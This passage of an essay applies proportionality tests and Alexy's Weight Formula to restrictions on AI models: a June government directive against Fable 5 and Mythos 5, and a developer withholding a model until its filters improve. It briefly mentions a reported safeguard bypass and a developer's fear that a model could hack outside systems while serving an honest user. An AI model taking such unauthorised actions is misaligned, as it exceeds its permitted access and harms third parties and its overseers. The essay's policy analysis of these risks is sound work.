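The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had a legitimate aim if officials wanted to keep hostile intelligence services from using the models. But its legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule the Commerce Department cited covers only military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries, and that the letter didn't specify which of those uses the models made possible.

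The ban was plausibly suitable for Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. It was much less suitable for Fable, because weaker public models could do what the reported bypass had made Fable do.

The directive clearly fails the necessity test, because officials could have barred only users from the listed countries, suspended only the models' security functions, or given Anthropic a few days to repair the classifier. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends vetting foreign staff at AI laboratories according to risk. The directive also balances harm and benefit poorly, since the ban took a widely used tool from people who couldn't change the trait that excluded them and did little to stop anyone from using the bypass.

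In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case that officials should stop the possible export first and settle the technical merits later. Given credible evidence, that argument could justify suspending the models for everyone for a few days, but not singling people out by nationality. People who accept emergency powers may still disagree about how long officials can wait before producing evidence. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. Failing the proportionality test doesn't make the directive unlawful, since American courts don't apply that test to export controls.

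### Withholding a model until its filters improve

Anthropic's November pause applies to general release. Suppose a developer instead withheld a model from everyone outside the company until its misuse filters improved. Preventing misuse is a legitimate aim, and withholding the model serves that aim as long as no equivalent model is available.

Whether a developer needs to withhold a model from everyone depends on which danger it fears. If it fears misuse by the public, it can give access only to vetted defenders. It could also release the model with filters that block too much, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Withholding the model from everyone would then be unnecessary. But Johnson reports that Anthropic was also concerned that a model might take unauthorised actions, such as hacking, and limited its own employees' use. Vetting users doesn't address that danger, because a model could break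 into an outside system while working for an honest user. Withholding may then be necessary, but the decision to end it should depend on the model's behaviour as well as the filters.

The restriction places a light burden on ordinary users, because they keep the older models. The burden on defenders grows each month as open-weight models catch up, so the restriction is proportionate as a short pause but not as an indefinite one. People would mainly disagree about how much to trust the developer. Someone who believes its unpublished tests will accept a longer pause than someone who wants to see an outside evaluation first.

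### Objections to balancing

Some critics say nobody can weigh values that share no common measure. In 1988, Justice Antonin Scalia compared such weighing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. A researcher's freedom and a patient's safety may be just as hard to compare. But *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* argues that this criticism matters in practice only if there is a convincing alternative. A developer has to admit the researcher or refuse her, and either way it ranks one value above the other. The tests of suitability and necessity also rule out many bad restrictions before anyone has to compare the values.

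Others object that balancing gives judges too much power. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, argues that judges decide how important each interest is and that Alexy's method does nothing to control them. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* recounts a related criticism by Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, that judges who review laws by balancing displace elected legislatures. The Weight Formula gives these critics some support, because its result can depend on the numbers chosen for the grades. Suppose a restriction prevents a serious harm on plausible evidence and imposes a certain, moderate burden. With grades of 1, 2 and 4, W is 4 × ½ / 2 = 1, a tie. Grades of 1, 2 and 3 would give 0.75, so the restriction would fail, while grades of 1, 3 and 9 would give 1.5, so it would pass.

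Alexy replies that judges must give reasons for each grade, and others can criticise those reasons. A German satirical magazine called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court awarded him damages. The Constitutional Court considered damages a serious burden on free expression. It judged "born Murderer" a moderate or light injury, because the magazine gave many people similar joke titles, and rejected damages for it. It judged "cripple" a serious humiliation and let damages stand. One can dispute either grade, but neither was arbitrary. The objection is stronger against a developer, which grades its own restrictions and may profit from them. The developer should publish its grades and reasons and let someone else review them.

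The philosopher Jürgen Habermas fears that balancing turns rights into ordinary interests, which a large enough benefit can always outweigh. He writes that a "fire wall" around rights then collapses. Alexy answers that a right gains strength faster than the burden on it grows, so hardly anything could justify the most extreme violations. Losing one tool is far from an extreme violation of a researcher's rights, but an identity check that exposes a dissident to her own government is much closer. Habermas could reply that some extreme violations could still be justified. A developer that shares this worry can exempt some rules from balancing, such as a rule against refusing applicants because of race, even if statistics appear to support refusal.
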